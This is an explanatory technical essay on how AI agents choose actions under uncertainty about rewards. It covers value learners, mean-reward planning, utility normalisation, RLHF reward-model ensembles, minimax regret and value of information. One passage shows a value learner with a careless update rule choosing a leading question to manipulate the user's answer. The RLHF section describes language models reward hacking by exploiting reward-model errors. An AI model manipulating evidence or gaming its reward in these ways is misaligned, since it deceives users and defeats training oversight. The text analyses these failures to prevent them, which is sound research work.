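Daniel Dewey proposed a general agent of this type in *Learning What to Value* (2011). He was concerned that an extremely capable agent built to maximise a reward signal would pursue that signal at the expense of human goals. His value learner has no fixed utility function. It has a set of candidates and a rule that gives each one a probability in light of everything the agent has observed and done. It chooses the action with the highest value of

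Σ P(h | a) Σ P(U | h) U(h),

where h is a possible complete history of what the agent sees and does, a is the action under consideration, and U is a candidate utility function. The inner sum scores a history by averaging the candidates, weighted by how probable each would be if that history came about. The outer sum weights the histories by how likely the action makes them.

*Value learners & wireheading* illustrates this with a drone that brings someone a sandwich. The right utility function rewards delivery to the office if the customer is there and to her home otherwise. Suppose the drone assigns a probability of 0.7 to her being at the office, and that a delivery to the right place is worth 1 and any other is worth 0. Flying straight to the office has an expected utility of 0.7. If the drone can check where she is, and doing so reduces the utility by 0.1, checking first has an expected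 utility of 0.9. The formula makes the drone check without a separate instruction to be curious, because it takes into account what the drone will believe later.

It can also give the agent a reason to manipulate the evidence. Suppose the agent can ask the user either an honest question about the project, which she answers correctly, or a leading question, which she always answers by saying the project is wonderful. Under a careless rule for P(U | h), any such reply might count as proof that the project is worth 0.9. The honest question then has an expected value of 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.66, since the agent would do the repair after a bad answer. The leading question has an expected value of 0.9, so the agent asks that one.

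With a proper prior and Bayes' rule this does not happen. The reply to the leading question is equally likely under both hypotheses, so the probability stays at 0.4 and the agent gains nothing by asking. More generally, whichever question the agent asks, its expected probability afterwards equals its current one. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, works out when some types of agent have a reason to steer their own learning, and gives an example of an "indifferent" agent that has none. The safety of Dewey's formula therefore depends on the rule that turns observations into probabilities.

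### Planning with the mean reward

An agent with thousands of candidate reward functions might seem to need thousands of plans. Often it needs just one. For a given policy, let d(s, a) be the expected number of times that the agent takes action a in state s, with each occasion discounted for its delay. The policy's value is then

V = Σ d(s, a) r(s, a).

In the short corridor of the earlier example, this is 3 steps at −1 each, or −3. The numbers d(s, a) depend on the policy and the transition probabilities but not on the rewards. When the rewards are uncertain, the average value of the policy is therefore

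E[V] = Σ d(s, a) E[r(s, a)].

This is the policy's value under the mean reward. Since that holds for every policy, the best policy for the mean reward also has the highest expected value. Chajewska and colleagues use this fact to recommend a treatment, putting each outcome's mean utility into an ordinary decision tree. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) infer a distribution over rewards from those that people wrote for separate environments, then use the mean reward to plan a robot's movements.

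In the running example, the project's mean worth is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.48. The repair is worth 0.5, so an agent that can learn nothing more should do the repair. It would make the same choice if it were certain that the project was worth 0.48, even though the project's true worth is either 0.2 or 0.9. Correlations between rewards do not affect this choice, because the mean of a sum of rewards equals the sum of their means whether or not the rewards are correlated.

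Ratner and colleagues call the method simple but note that it disregards uncertainty about the reward. Another drawback is that the distribution helps a patient only once somebody has questioned her. Until then, her doctor will plan with the population's average utilities, much like the clinicians with their universal function.

### When the mean is not enough

The derivation treats d(s, a) as independent of the unknown rewards, which fails if whatever makes a goal valuable also changes what happens. Suppose the agent has three days, and repairs are worth 0.5 a day. If the project is worth 0.9 a day, it lasts all three days. If it is worth 0.2, it lasts one day and the agent spends the other two on repairs. Starting the project then has an expected total of 0.4 × 2.7 + 0.6 × 1.2 = 1.80, against 1.50 for three days of repairs. An agent that plans with averages expects 1.8 days on the project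 at 0.48 and 1.2 days of repairs at 0.5, for a total of about 1.46, so it wrongly chooses repairs. Its estimate is too low because the project lasts longest when it is worth most. The agent can avoid the mistake by treating the project's worth as a hidden part of the state, but it must then plan for each possible worth separately.

The derivation also compares policies that never respond to news about the reward. Suppose the agent has two days, and one day on the project will reveal its worth. Two days of repairs give 1.0. If the agent starts with the project, it expects 0.48 on the first day and 0.66 on the second, because it can then continue if the project is good or switch to repairs if not. The total is 1.14, so the agent should start with the project even though its mean is lower. News may also come from reflection, without an experiment or question. *Learning the Value of Value Learning*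 (London and Mohseni, 2025) extends the theory of rational choice to agents that refine their values.

Finally, V must be a plain sum of rewards. If the user cares about a curved function of the total, as Lazzati and Metelli's model allows, applying the function to the average total gives a different result from averaging the function's values. A mean reward then leaves out information that the agent needs.

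### Doubling the utilities under one hypothesis

Planning with the mean has a deeper difficulty because the unit of a utility function is arbitrary. Suppose the designer doubles every utility under the hypothesis that the project is worth 0.9, so that the repair is worth 1.0 and the project 1.8.

| | Probability | Repair | Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project worth 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Project worth 0.9, original units | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
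| Project worth 0.9, doubled units | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Expected value, original units | | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Expected value, doubled units | | 0.70 | 0.84 |

The doubling would not change any choice made by someone sure of the second hypothesis, including choices between gambles, but it makes the agent prefer the project. Boutilier (2003) describes this sensitivity in "expected expected utility", which an agent gets by averaging over utility functions, and examines when such averages make sense.

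Philosophers and economists know the same problem from comparisons between people. Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, give the example of Alice, who is choosing between coffee and tea, and Bob, who is choosing between beer and vodka. Their utility functions alone give no meaning to the claim that Alice's difference is twice as great as Bob's. The same goes for two moral theories, or for two guesses about what one user wants. (Putting different tasks on one scale raises related questions.)

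### Ways to fix the scale

The simplest remedy is to use the same anchor outcomes throughout, as Chajewska and colleagues do for every patient and the running example does for both hypotheses. This rules out doubling the utilities under one hypothesis, and the repair has the higher mean utility. But it assumes that the gap between the anchors matters equally under every hypothesis, and the preferences themselves give no reason to choose these two outcomes as anchors. If the designer instead gave the project 0 and the best outcome 1 under both hypotheses, the repair would get 0.375 if the project is poor and −4 if it is good. Its mean would be about −1.4, against 0 for the project, so the designer would choose the project instead. Anchors work best when there is independent reason to think that the gap between them matters equally under every hypothesis.

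Range normalisation rescales each utility function so that its minimum is 0 and its maximum is 1. If the agent applies it to the two available jobs, the repair gets 1 and the project 0 under the first hypothesis, and the reverse under the second. The expected values are then 0.6 and 0.4, which are just the probabilities of the hypotheses and don't reflect how much is at stake. If the project were worth 0.45 instead of 0.2 under the first hypothesis, its mean on the anchored scale would rise to 0.63, well above the repair's. Range normalisation would still choose the repair, because it treats a possible loss of 0.05 as equal to a possible gain of 0.4. Taking the range over all conceivable outcomes would preserve some of the difference in stakes, but a single extreme outcome that will never occur could then shrink every ordinary difference to almost nothing.

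Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord reject the earlier statistical methods and propose giving each utility function the same variance across the options. They claim that this most plausibly gives every person or theory an "equal say", and the book *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) builds a chapter on their paper. Every option affects the variance, not just the two extremes that range normalisation uses. The two methods agree when there are only two options. In both, an option that nobody should choose can affect the result.

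Suppose the agent could also sort an archive, a job worth 0 if the project is poor and 0.7 if it is good. After range normalisation, the repair still has an expected value of 0.60, but the project now has 0.64 and the archive 0.20. With equal variances, the project has 0.39 and the repair 0.29. So adding a job that ranks last under both methods makes the agent switch from the repair to the project.

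Stuart Armstrong, who worked on this problem with the same three philosophers, writes in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that their search for a principled method "in a certain sense" failed. He adds that methods of this kind cannot be independent of irrelevant alternatives or immune to lying unless one utility function alone determines the result. Lying matters when the utility functions belong to people, who may exaggerate. It is also not obvious why rival guesses about a single user should have equal influence. If one guess is that she hardly cares which job the agent does, normalising its variance magnifies a difference she would barely notice.

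*Loudness* (Fallenstein and Stiennon, 2014) shows that the agent's choices depend on only one number per hypothesis. The paper separates each utility function into a version that runs from 0 to 1 and a scale, the distance between its minimum and maximum. A hypothesis's loudness is its probability multiplied by its scale, with the products rescaled to sum to 1. In the doubled example, where the worst and best outcomes set the range, the products are 0.6 × 1 and 0.4 × 2, so the loudnesses are about 0.43 and 0.57. Averaging the original utilities with these weights gives 0.5 for the repair and 0.6 for the project, so the agent chooses the project, as before. Doubling the units therefore has the same effect as raising the favourable hypothesis's weight from 0.40 to 0.57.

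A designer who chooses loudnesses need not choose probabilities and scales separately, but the analysis does not determine which loudnesses to choose. Evidence can support a probability, but a loudness also depends on a judgement about how strong the preferences are under each hypothesis. Fallenstein and Stiennon note that MacAskill finds grounds for such judgements in many moral cases. They see no canonical grounds when an agent is learning another agent's utility function, because that function only describes the other agent's choices.

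How serious this problem is depends on why the project's worth is unknown. If the user knows what she wants and is unsure only what the project will achieve, she has one utility function, and its parts cannot be rescaled separately. The sandwich drone's problem is similar, since a single utility function that rewards delivery to wherever the customer is would work equally well. If the uncertainty is about her existing preferences, her answers about shared anchors provide a reasonable way to put the hypotheses on a common scale, though that scale is still a convention. The problem is hardest when she has not yet formed a preference. The hypotheses then describe different people she might become, and she may have no settled view of how much each one's wishes should count.

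### Ensembles of reward models

Developers of language models face these problems on a large scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns to score answers from people's comparisons of them, and developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly. As training proceeds, the language model's answers become unlike those the reward model learnt from. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) points out that ordinary reward models cannot indicate when their predictions have become unreliable. The language model may then exploit the reward model's mistakes to get higher scores for worse answers, which researchers call reward hacking.

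The most common remedy is to train an ensemble of reward models from different random starting settings and use their disagreement to measure uncertainty. To save computing power, many developers have the models share one large network and train only small final layers separately. A Bayesian reward model instead has a Gaussian prior on its final-layer weights and computes a mean and standard deviation for each score. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) likewise treats the reward as a hidden random variable and infers its distribution from a few demonstrations.

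Comparisons leave each model's zero point free, so the scale problem returns here. If one model scores two answers 1 and 3 and another scores them 101 and 103, the gap of 100 between the models looks like great uncertainty, even though they agree on the difference between the answers. *RewardUQ* (2026) warns that developers often overlook this, and adds a training penalty that keeps each model's scores centred on zero. The study compared a Bayesian final layer with three kinds of ensemble or approximate ensemble, using language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The Bayesian layer ranked highest in most settings, but an ensemble of small final layers beat it on one training set. The language model's size and starting point mattered most, and methods that left the large network unchanged did much better if it had already learnt to judge answers. *RewardUQ* measured only the quality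 of the uncertainty estimates and did not test whether using them led to better language models.

Most developers who estimate doubt use it to lower the score. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a multiple of the estimated uncertainty when a program picks the best of several answers. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive several such rules from one formula for a pessimistic reward,

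−β log E[exp(−r/β)],

where β is positive. When β is very large, this equals the mean, and as β approaches 0 it approaches the lowest possible reward. If r has a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and variance σ², it equals μ − σ²/(2β), which matches a popular rule that subtracts a multiple of the ensemble's variance.

In the running example, the project's pessimistic reward is about 0.42 at β = 1 and about 0.25 at β = 0.1. The Gaussian shortcut is accurate at β = 1 but gives −0.11 at β = 0.1, even though the project is worth at least 0.2. Hahami and colleagues show the same fault in an ensemble of ten models in which eight rate an answer highly and two do not. They still recommend the shortcut as a default, because a small ensemble cannot reveal the finer shape of the distribution.

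Pessimism needs a justification, since an agent that trusts its probabilities and will learn nothing more should use the mean. The formula alone does not justify it, because Hahami and colleagues also derive an optimistic version, with the signs reversed, that raises uncertain rewards. The best argument for pessimism is that the probabilities become untrustworthy when a program searches for high scores, because it tends to find answers that the reward models score too highly. Hahami and colleagues therefore require calibration, meaning that the estimated uncertainty must track how uncertain the reward really is. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* provides intervals with a statistical guarantee, but such guarantees usually assume that new cases resemble the ones used to set the intervals, and training undermines that assumption.

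Ensembles do help. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) includes a proof that they reduce reward hacking. Their weakness is any error that all the members share. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split each model's error into a part common to all J models and a part of its own. Once the models use a common scale, the variance of the ensemble's average error is

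Var(common part) + Var(own part)/J.

Adding models shrinks only the second term. If the errors have equal variances and an average correlation of ρ, then J models are equivalent to J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten models are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and adding more can never raise that number above two.

Disagreement between the models reflects only the errors they don't share, so they can all agree and all be wrong. Afrin and Shihab prove that no one can detect a shared error that varies from answer to answer using the models' scores alone. Such errors do more harm when a program picks the highest-scoring answer from a larger set. Their upper bound on how much the score overstates that answer's quality, apart from a constant offset, grows from about 2.1 standard deviations of the ensemble's error with 10 answers to 3.7 with 1,000.

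Reward models that learn from the same human judgements tend to share those people's mistakes. If nobody who labelled the answers knew what a new line of research was worth, the models may still agree on a score for it. Afrin and Shihab conclude that developers need an outside measure of quality or further assumptions about the errors. A single stronger judge is not enough, because random errors in its verdicts cannot be told apart from an error that all the reward models share. Two outside measures with independent errors avoid this problem, and Afrin and Shihab suggest pairing an exact verifier with a language model that is not one of the reward models.

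## Choosing a policy when only bounds on the reward are known

An expert may say that the new project is worth between 0.2 and 0.9 but refuse to say which values are more likely. Without probabilities, the agent can't calculate a mean reward, but it can still compare its options by how badly each could turn out. There are several ways to do this, and they rank the repair and the project differently.

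### The feasible reward set

The feasible reward set contains every reward function that fits what the designer knows so far, without assigning probabilities to them. Regan and Boutilier build it from limits stated by a user or expert, answers to questions, and observed behaviour. In the simplest cases, each piece of information is a linear inequality, such as r(project) ≥ 0.6 from a bound query or r(project) ≥ r(archive) from comparing the project with sorting an archive. Together the inequalities enclose a region with flat sides, called a polytope. For two rewards with separate upper and lower bounds, the region is a rectangle, and a comparison between them cuts it diagonally.

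*Active Preference Elicitation via Adjustable Robust Optimization* (Vayanos, McElfresh and colleagues, 2020) proposes using such sets to help officials in Los Angeles County, which has about 22,000 housing places for an estimated 58,000 homeless people. The officials find it hard to say how much efficiency they would give up for fairness, but they can say which of two allocation policies' results they prefer. Each answer removes from the set the utility functions that contradict it.

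Feasible sets are vulnerable to mistakes because a wrong answer permanently removes the true reward from the set. If the agent instead uses a probability distribution that allows for errors, later answers can outweigh a wrong one. Regan and Boutilier leave mistaken answers to future work, and Vayanos and colleagues cite a method by Bertsimas and O'Hair that allows for some inconsistent answers.

### Maximin and the percentile criterion

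The agent can discard an option if another is at least as good under every feasible reward and better under at least one. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) reports that decision theorists agree on this rule, and that the hard part is choosing among the remaining options. The agent can't discard either the repair or the project this way, since each is better than the other under some feasible reward.

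The maximin rule selects the policy whose lowest possible value is highest. The repair is worth 0.5 whatever happens and the project may be worth only 0.2, so the agent does the repair. It would still choose the repair if the project were worth between 0.49 and 1, giving up a possible gain of 0.5 to avoid a possible loss of 0.01.

When only the rewards are uncertain, a maximin policy is often easy to compute. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) shows that for a finite list of possible reward functions the problem is a linear program, a type of optimisation that standard software solves quickly. The program finds the highest number t for which some policy has a value of at least t under every reward function on the list. This works because the value of a fixed policy is a weighted sum of the rewards. The best policy may have to choose at random. If one of two actions gives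 a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, but it isn't known which, always taking the same action guarantees only 0, while choosing by coin flip guarantees an average of 0.5.

Manski's *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice* describes a medical problem that resembles the choice between the repair and the project. An old treatment has a known success rate, and a new one has an unknown rate that a trial can help estimate. A planner must decide in advance how to respond to each possible trial result. Any plan that sometimes uses the new treatment does worse than the old treatment if the new one is inferior. A maximin planner will therefore keep the old treatment even if every patient in the trial recovers. The statistician Leonard Savage had this kind of result in mind when he called the maximin rule "ultra-pessimistic" in 1951.

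Delage and Mannor, in *Percentile Optimization in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes with Application to Efficient Exploration*, propose a percentile criterion as a compromise between optimism and pessimism. The designer chooses a confidence level, say 90%, and looks for the policy that guarantees the highest value with at least that probability. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) argues that such guarantees make a policy less likely to disappoint the people who rely on it, although finding the best policy by this criterion is NP-hard.

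Unlike maximin, the percentile criterion requires a probability distribution, not just bounds. With the earlier probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the agent can be 90% confident only that the project is worth at least 0.2, so it does the repair. It would choose the project only at a confidence level of 40% or lower. If the project had a 95% chance of being good, the agent would choose it at the 90% level even if a bad project were catastrophic, because the criterion ignores how bad the other 5% of cases are. As Regan and Boutilier observe, the criterion can be less pessimistic than maximin, but it does not limit how badly a policy may perform.

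### Minimax regret

A policy's regret is how much less value it achieves than the best policy for the true reward. If the project is worth 0.9, an agent that does the repair has a regret of 0.4. If the project is worth 0.2, an agent that does the project has a regret of 0.3. The minimax-regret rule selects the option with the smallest worst-case regret, which here is the project.

| Choice | Worth if the project is poor | Worth if the project is good | Lowest worth | Largest regret |
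|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| New project | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Project with probability 4/7, otherwise repair | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

The last row shows that the agent can do better by choosing at random. If it does the project with probability x, its expected regret is 0.3x when the project is poor and 0.4(1 − x) when it is good. Raising x increases the first and reduces the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at x = 4/7. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives the general result for two options. If the possible losses are D and E, the two expected regrets are equal at DE/(D + E), which here is 0.12/0.7, or about 0.17.

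That figure is an average over the random choice. Once the agent has chosen, it may still lose 0.3 or 0.4. If the same decision recurs daily and the agent never learns how the project is going, it can instead work on the project four days in every seven, which gives an average regret of 0.17 a day without randomizing. Grand-Clément points out that random policies can also be hard to explain, for instance to doctors.

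*Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) gives a rule for cases where randomising is not allowed. A planner adds the largest and smallest possible advantages of a treatment over no treatment, and uses the treatment if the sum is positive. The project's advantage over the repair lies between −0.3 and 0.4, which add up to 0.1, so the agent should do the project. Equivalently, the midpoint of the project's range, 0.55, is above the repair's 0.5. With these two jobs and no randomising, minimax regret thus leads to the same choice as a flat probability distribution between the bounds. The designer still has to make a judgement, now about the bounds. If the expert lowered the upper bound from 0.9 to 0.75, the midpoint would fall to 0.475 and the agent would do the repair.

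Minimax regret is less sensitive than maximin to an arbitrary choice of zero point. Suppose the designer subtracts 0.6 from the utility of both jobs under the hypothesis that the project is good. This would not affect the choices of anyone sure of that hypothesis. But the repair's lowest utility is now −0.1 and the project's is still 0.2, so maximin favours the project. The largest regrets remain 0.4 for the repair and 0.3 for the project, because regrets are differences between utilities under the same hypothesis. Minimax regret still depends on the choice of unit, however. If the designer doubles both utilities under the hypothesis that the project is poor, the project's largest regret rises to 0.6 and the agent does the repair. The designer therefore needs a common scale for utilities across hypotheses, even without using probabilities.

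In Manski's medical problem, minimax regret also makes much better use of the trial. If any success rate is possible for the new treatment, the minimax-regret plan is close to using whichever treatment has the higher success rate on the evidence so far. However, Manski notes that minimax regret ignores the data when patients differ in a continuous trait, such as blood pressure, and the planner assumes nothing about how results at one value relate to results at another.

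### Computing a minimax-regret policy

In an MDP, the agent has to compare whole policies, and there may be very many of them. Regan and Boutilier describe each policy by its visitation frequencies, the discounted counts written d(s, a) earlier. These must satisfy one equation for each state:

Σ d(s, a) = α(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) d(s′, a′).

The left side adds up the visits to state s over all actions. On the right, α(s) is the probability of starting in s, and the last sum counts arrivals from every state s′ and action a′. Any non-negative numbers that satisfy these equations belong to some policy, and dividing d(s, a) by the total for its state gives the probability with which that policy takes the action. The software can therefore search over the frequencies instead of the policies. Writing r·d for the sum of r(s, a) d(s, a), which is the policy's value, Regan and Boutilier define regret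 in three stages:

R(d, r) = max (r·g − r·d), over all policies g;

MR(d) = max R(d, r), over all feasible rewards r;

MMR = min MR(d), over all policies d.

R(d, r) is the regret of policy d if r is the true reward. MR(d) is its largest regret under any feasible reward, and MMR is the smallest MR(d) that any policy achieves. Regan and Boutilier compare minimizing MR(d) to a game in which the agent chooses a policy, and an imaginary adversary then chooses the reward and a rival policy to make the agent's loss as large as possible. If the agent chooses a policy that achieves MMR, no other policy can outperform it by more than MMR, whichever feasible reward is true.

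Planning backwards from the last step, as many methods do, does not seem to work here because it would let the adversary choose a new reward at each step. Suppose the agent does the project on Monday and the repair on Tuesday. An adversary who could change the reward overnight would make the project worth 0.2 on Monday and 0.9 on Tuesday, for a regret of 0.7. But the project's true value is the same on both days, so the regret cannot exceed 0.4.

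Regan and Boutilier instead look for the smallest number δ such that r·g − r·d ≤ δ for every rival policy g and feasible reward r. This gives infinitely many constraints. Only the corners of the feasible set matter, but there can be far too many to list. With separate bounds on 50 rewards, the set has 2⁵⁰ corners, about a million billion.

Their solution is constraint generation, which starts with few constraints and adds others as needed. A master problem finds the best policy against the adversary's choices found so far. A subproblem then finds the reward and rival policy for which this policy falls short by the most. If the shortfall is greater than the master problem's estimate, the program adds that pair as a constraint and solves the master problem again.

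In the running example, suppose the agent starts with the repair.

1. The subproblem finds that the adversary's best reply is to make the project worth 0.9, which causes a regret of 0.4. This adds the constraint 0.4(1 − x) ≤ δ, where x is the probability of doing the project.
2. The master problem sets x = 1 and δ = 0, since always doing the project satisfies the only constraint. The subproblem replies with a worth of 0.2 and a regret of 0.3, which adds 0.3x ≤ δ.
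3. The master problem now sets x = 4/7 and δ = 0.17. The subproblem finds no regret greater than 0.17, so the calculation ends.

The program can also stop early and still give bounds on the answer, because the true minimax regret is at least the master problem's δ and at most the regret that the subproblem finds. After the second round, these bounds are 0 and 0.3. In tests on 20 random MDPs with ten states and five actions, the gap between the bounds shrank quickly in the early rounds.

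The master problem is an ordinary linear program, but the subproblem is much harder because both the reward and the rival policy are unknown, and the rival's value depends on their product. Regan and Boutilier turn the subproblem into a mixed-integer program, with a variable for each state and action that is 1 if the rival takes that action in that state and 0 otherwise. Other constraints make the value of each state equal to the long-term value of the chosen action. The solver may have to try many combinations of zeros and ones. With ten states and five actions, there are 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, deterministic policies.

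The computing time grew faster than linearly with the number of states, so the exact method is practical only for small MDPs. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (Oh and Kim, 2012) cites a proof by Xu and Mannor that the problem is NP-hard, and speeds up a different method that first lists every policy that could be optimal. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (Lutz, Vos and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard even for a finite list of possible environments, which may differ in transition probabilities as well as rewards.

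Regan and Boutilier also test a faster approximation, a linear relaxation that lets the variables in the subproblem take fractional values. This makes the rival's calculated value unreliable, but the subproblem still selects a feasible reward. The program can solve an ordinary MDP for this reward and use the rival's true value in the new constraint. Over 100 runs for each problem size, the average error in minimax regret was well under 10%, and the error in the subproblem did not grow with the number of states. For the earlier computing-resource problem, each calculation took less than three seconds.

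The relaxation may, however, miss the most damaging reward, so the regret it computes can be too low. Even if its average error is small, it does not provide the worst-case guarantee that was the reason for using minimax regret. A designer who needs that guarantee can solve the exact subproblem once for the final policy, if the MDP is small enough.

### An unchosen activity can change the choice

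Suppose the agent could also write a warning to other teams about projects like this one. The warning is worth 0.9 if the project is poor and 0.1 if the project is good. The agent must choose one of the three jobs without randomising.

| Job | Regret if the project is poor | Regret if the project is good | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| New project | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
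| Warning | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Adding the option to write the warning makes the agent switch from the project to the repair, even though it does not write the warning and neither the project nor the repair has changed. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2012) gives a similar example, in which a robot on a delivery can continue or check the goods first. Adding a riskier version of continuing makes the robot continue instead of checking, even though it does not choose the riskier version. Expected utility and maximin never reverse the order of two options when another is added.

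Randomising does not always prevent the problem. With the warning above, the agent would mix the project and the warning, so it would at least use the new activity. But suppose a shorter warning is worth 0.6 if the project is poor and 0 if it is good. The agent would never write this warning, but having the option still lowers the best probability of doing the project from 4/7 to 3/7.

The statistician Herman Chernoff objected to minimax regret on these grounds in 1954. He felt that a reasonable rule should not let an undesirable option affect the choice among the others, a condition economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) points out a practical danger when a planner chooses between projects that several firms propose. A firm that wants to sell the repair could also propose the warning, knowing that the planner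 will reject it and then prefer the repair.

Minimax regret can also make an agent change its plans when an option expires. Suppose the agent must send the warning by noon. In the morning it plans to do the repair in the afternoon, but after noon only the repair and the project are left, and minimax regret favours the project. The agent has changed its plan without learning anything about what either job is worth. It could avoid this by continuing to count the missed warning as an option, but then its choice would depend on something it can no longer do. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) sets out conditions under which an agent using a form of minimax regret keeps to its earlier plans.

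Defenders reply that the warning is relevant even if nobody chooses it. Regret measures how far a result falls short of the best one available. If the project is poor, the best available result has risen from 0.5 to 0.9, so choosing the project has become a bigger mistake. *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* (Stoye, 2011) and other papers derive minimax regret from weaker conditions than Chernoff's. One such condition, in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, is that a new option must not affect the choice among the old ones if, in every case, some old option is at least as good. Adding a job worth 0.4 if the project is poor and 0.8 if it is good would therefore make no difference.

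*Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) adds that Chernoff stated his view without arguing for it, and that violating his condition does not lead anyone to choose a dominated option. This is a fair defence of the rule when the list of options is fixed and complete. It is less convincing for an agent with an open-ended choice of activities, because somebody must decide which possibilities to include, and that decision can determine what the agent does.

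### When a guarantee is worth more than a good average

Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, accept that averaging is appropriate when a designer can put sensible probabilities on the user's utilities. They argue that she often can't, because plausible probabilities for a wide range of users are hard to construct and calculate with, while bounds are easier to obtain and update. The largest regret is also an upper limit on the expected regret, whatever the true probabilities are.

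They also report that good average results do not satisfy some clients of automated purchasing systems. These clients do not want to "leave money on the table", and they want a firm limit on how much more they could have saved by answering further questions. Boutilier and colleagues call a good average "cold comfort" to a user whose own decision turns out badly. A guarantee is therefore most valuable when one person makes a large decision only once, since later gains will not make up for a loss. It also helps someone who must justify a decision to others who disagree about the probabilities.

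The guarantee's effect on average regret depends on those probabilities. If the project has a 40% chance of being good, the repair has an average regret of 0.16 and the 4/7 mixture has 0.17. Many people would accept this increase of about 0.01 to reduce the largest expected regret from 0.4 to 0.17. If 95 of every 100 similar projects have turned out poor, the repair's average regret falls to 0.02 while the mixture's stays at 0.17. Using only the bounds would then waste good evidence, especially if the agent faces many such choices and its gains and losses average out.

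Limiting regret also doesn't limit harm, because the least bad option has no regret even when all the options are bad. Suppose the user will go bankrupt if the day's work is worth less than 0.3. The project has the smaller maximum regret, but she should prefer the repair. Only the repair is certain to keep her solvent, so maximin suits her better despite its pessimism.

Both kinds of guarantee fail if the true reward lies outside the feasible set. Wider bounds make this less likely, but they usually increase the smallest regret the agent can guarantee. If that regret is too large, the designer can ask the user another question to narrow the bounds.

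## Which question to ask next, and when to stop asking

Every question takes some of the user's time, and her answer may not change what the agent does. Before asking, the agent can estimate how much an answer is likely to improve its decision. Decision analysts call this expected improvement the value of information, an idea that Howard Raiffa, Robert Schlaifer and Ronald Howard developed in the 1960s. The agent can use it to choose a question and to decide when to stop asking.

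### What an answer is worth

In the running example, an agent that asks nothing does the repair and gets an expected value of 0.50. An answer from a user who is always right raises this to 0.66, as with the honest question to Dewey's value learner, so the value of information is 0.16.

Now suppose her answer is right only 80% of the time, whether the project is good or poor. She will call the project good with probability 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44. If she does, the probability that it is good rises to 0.32/0.44, or about 0.73, and its mean worth rises to 0.71, so the agent does the project. If she calls it poor, its mean worth falls to 0.30 and the agent does the repair. The expected value is 0.44 × 0.71 + 0.56 × 0.5, or about 0.59, so her answer is worth only 0.09.

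If her answer is right with probability q, following it changes the expected value by

0.16q − 0.18(1 − q).

The first term is the gain from switching to a good project, and the second is the loss from switching to a poor one. At q = 0.52 the result is negative, so the agent should do the repair whatever she says. Her answer is slightly better than a guess but worth nothing, because it cannot change the decision.

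The agent should ask only if the value of the answer exceeds the loss from asking, both measured on the same scale as the value of the jobs. If that loss is 0.12, it should ask a user who is always right but not one who is right 80% of the time. If the agent has to commit to one job for ten days, either user's answer is worth ten times as much but the loss from asking is the same, so it should ask either user.

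### An interview about prenatal tests

Chajewska and colleagues turn this calculation into an interview that repeats four steps:

1. The program finds the best strategy for the mean utilities.
2. It estimates the expected loss from stopping there. To do this, it draws many possible utility functions from the current distribution, finds the best strategy for each, and averages how far the current strategy falls short.
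3. If the expected loss is below a threshold chosen in advance, the program recommends the current strategy and stops.
4. Otherwise it asks the standard-gamble question with the highest value of information, updates the distribution and returns to the first step.

In the running example, the expected loss from doing the repair is 0.16, the same as the value of a perfect answer. The two are always equal if the answer would reveal all the utilities, because both measure the gap between deciding now and deciding with full knowledge. The interview therefore ends when even full knowledge would add less than the threshold. Chajewska and colleagues do not subtract a penalty for each question, but they note that doing so would be easy. The penalty could depend on difficulty. For instance, questions near the point of indifference are harder, and a second question in a row about the same outcome is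 easier than returning to an outcome discussed some time ago.

Each standard-gamble question needs an outcome and a probability p for the lottery. p can take infinitely many values, but the program has to consider only a few. If the utilities of different outcomes are independent, the expected utility of a strategy is a straight line when plotted against the utility of one outcome. The best strategy changes only where two of these lines cross, and Chajewska and colleagues prove that the most valuable p is always at such a crossing. They also prove that the number of strategies that can be best as that utility varies is at most the number of nodes in the decision tree, so the program has few crossings to check.

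For example, suppose the project's worth is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9, and the repair and the project tie when the project is worth 0.5. Asking whether the project is worth more than 0.5 has a value of 0.10, but asking whether it is worth more than 0.8 has a value of only 0.04, because the answer will usually be no, which leaves the agent unsure which job is better.

Chajewska and colleagues tested the method on a simplified model of prenatal diagnosis. A woman can have one of two tests or neither, and then decide whether to end the pregnancy. Both tests can detect Down's syndrome but raise the risk of miscarriage. The model has 108 outcomes, although some never occur in practice. The researchers estimated the prior from four fifths of the 51 utility functions already mentioned and tested the interview on the rest, for every possible age of the mother.

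| Stopping threshold | Average number of questions | Most questions | Average loss of utility | Largest loss |
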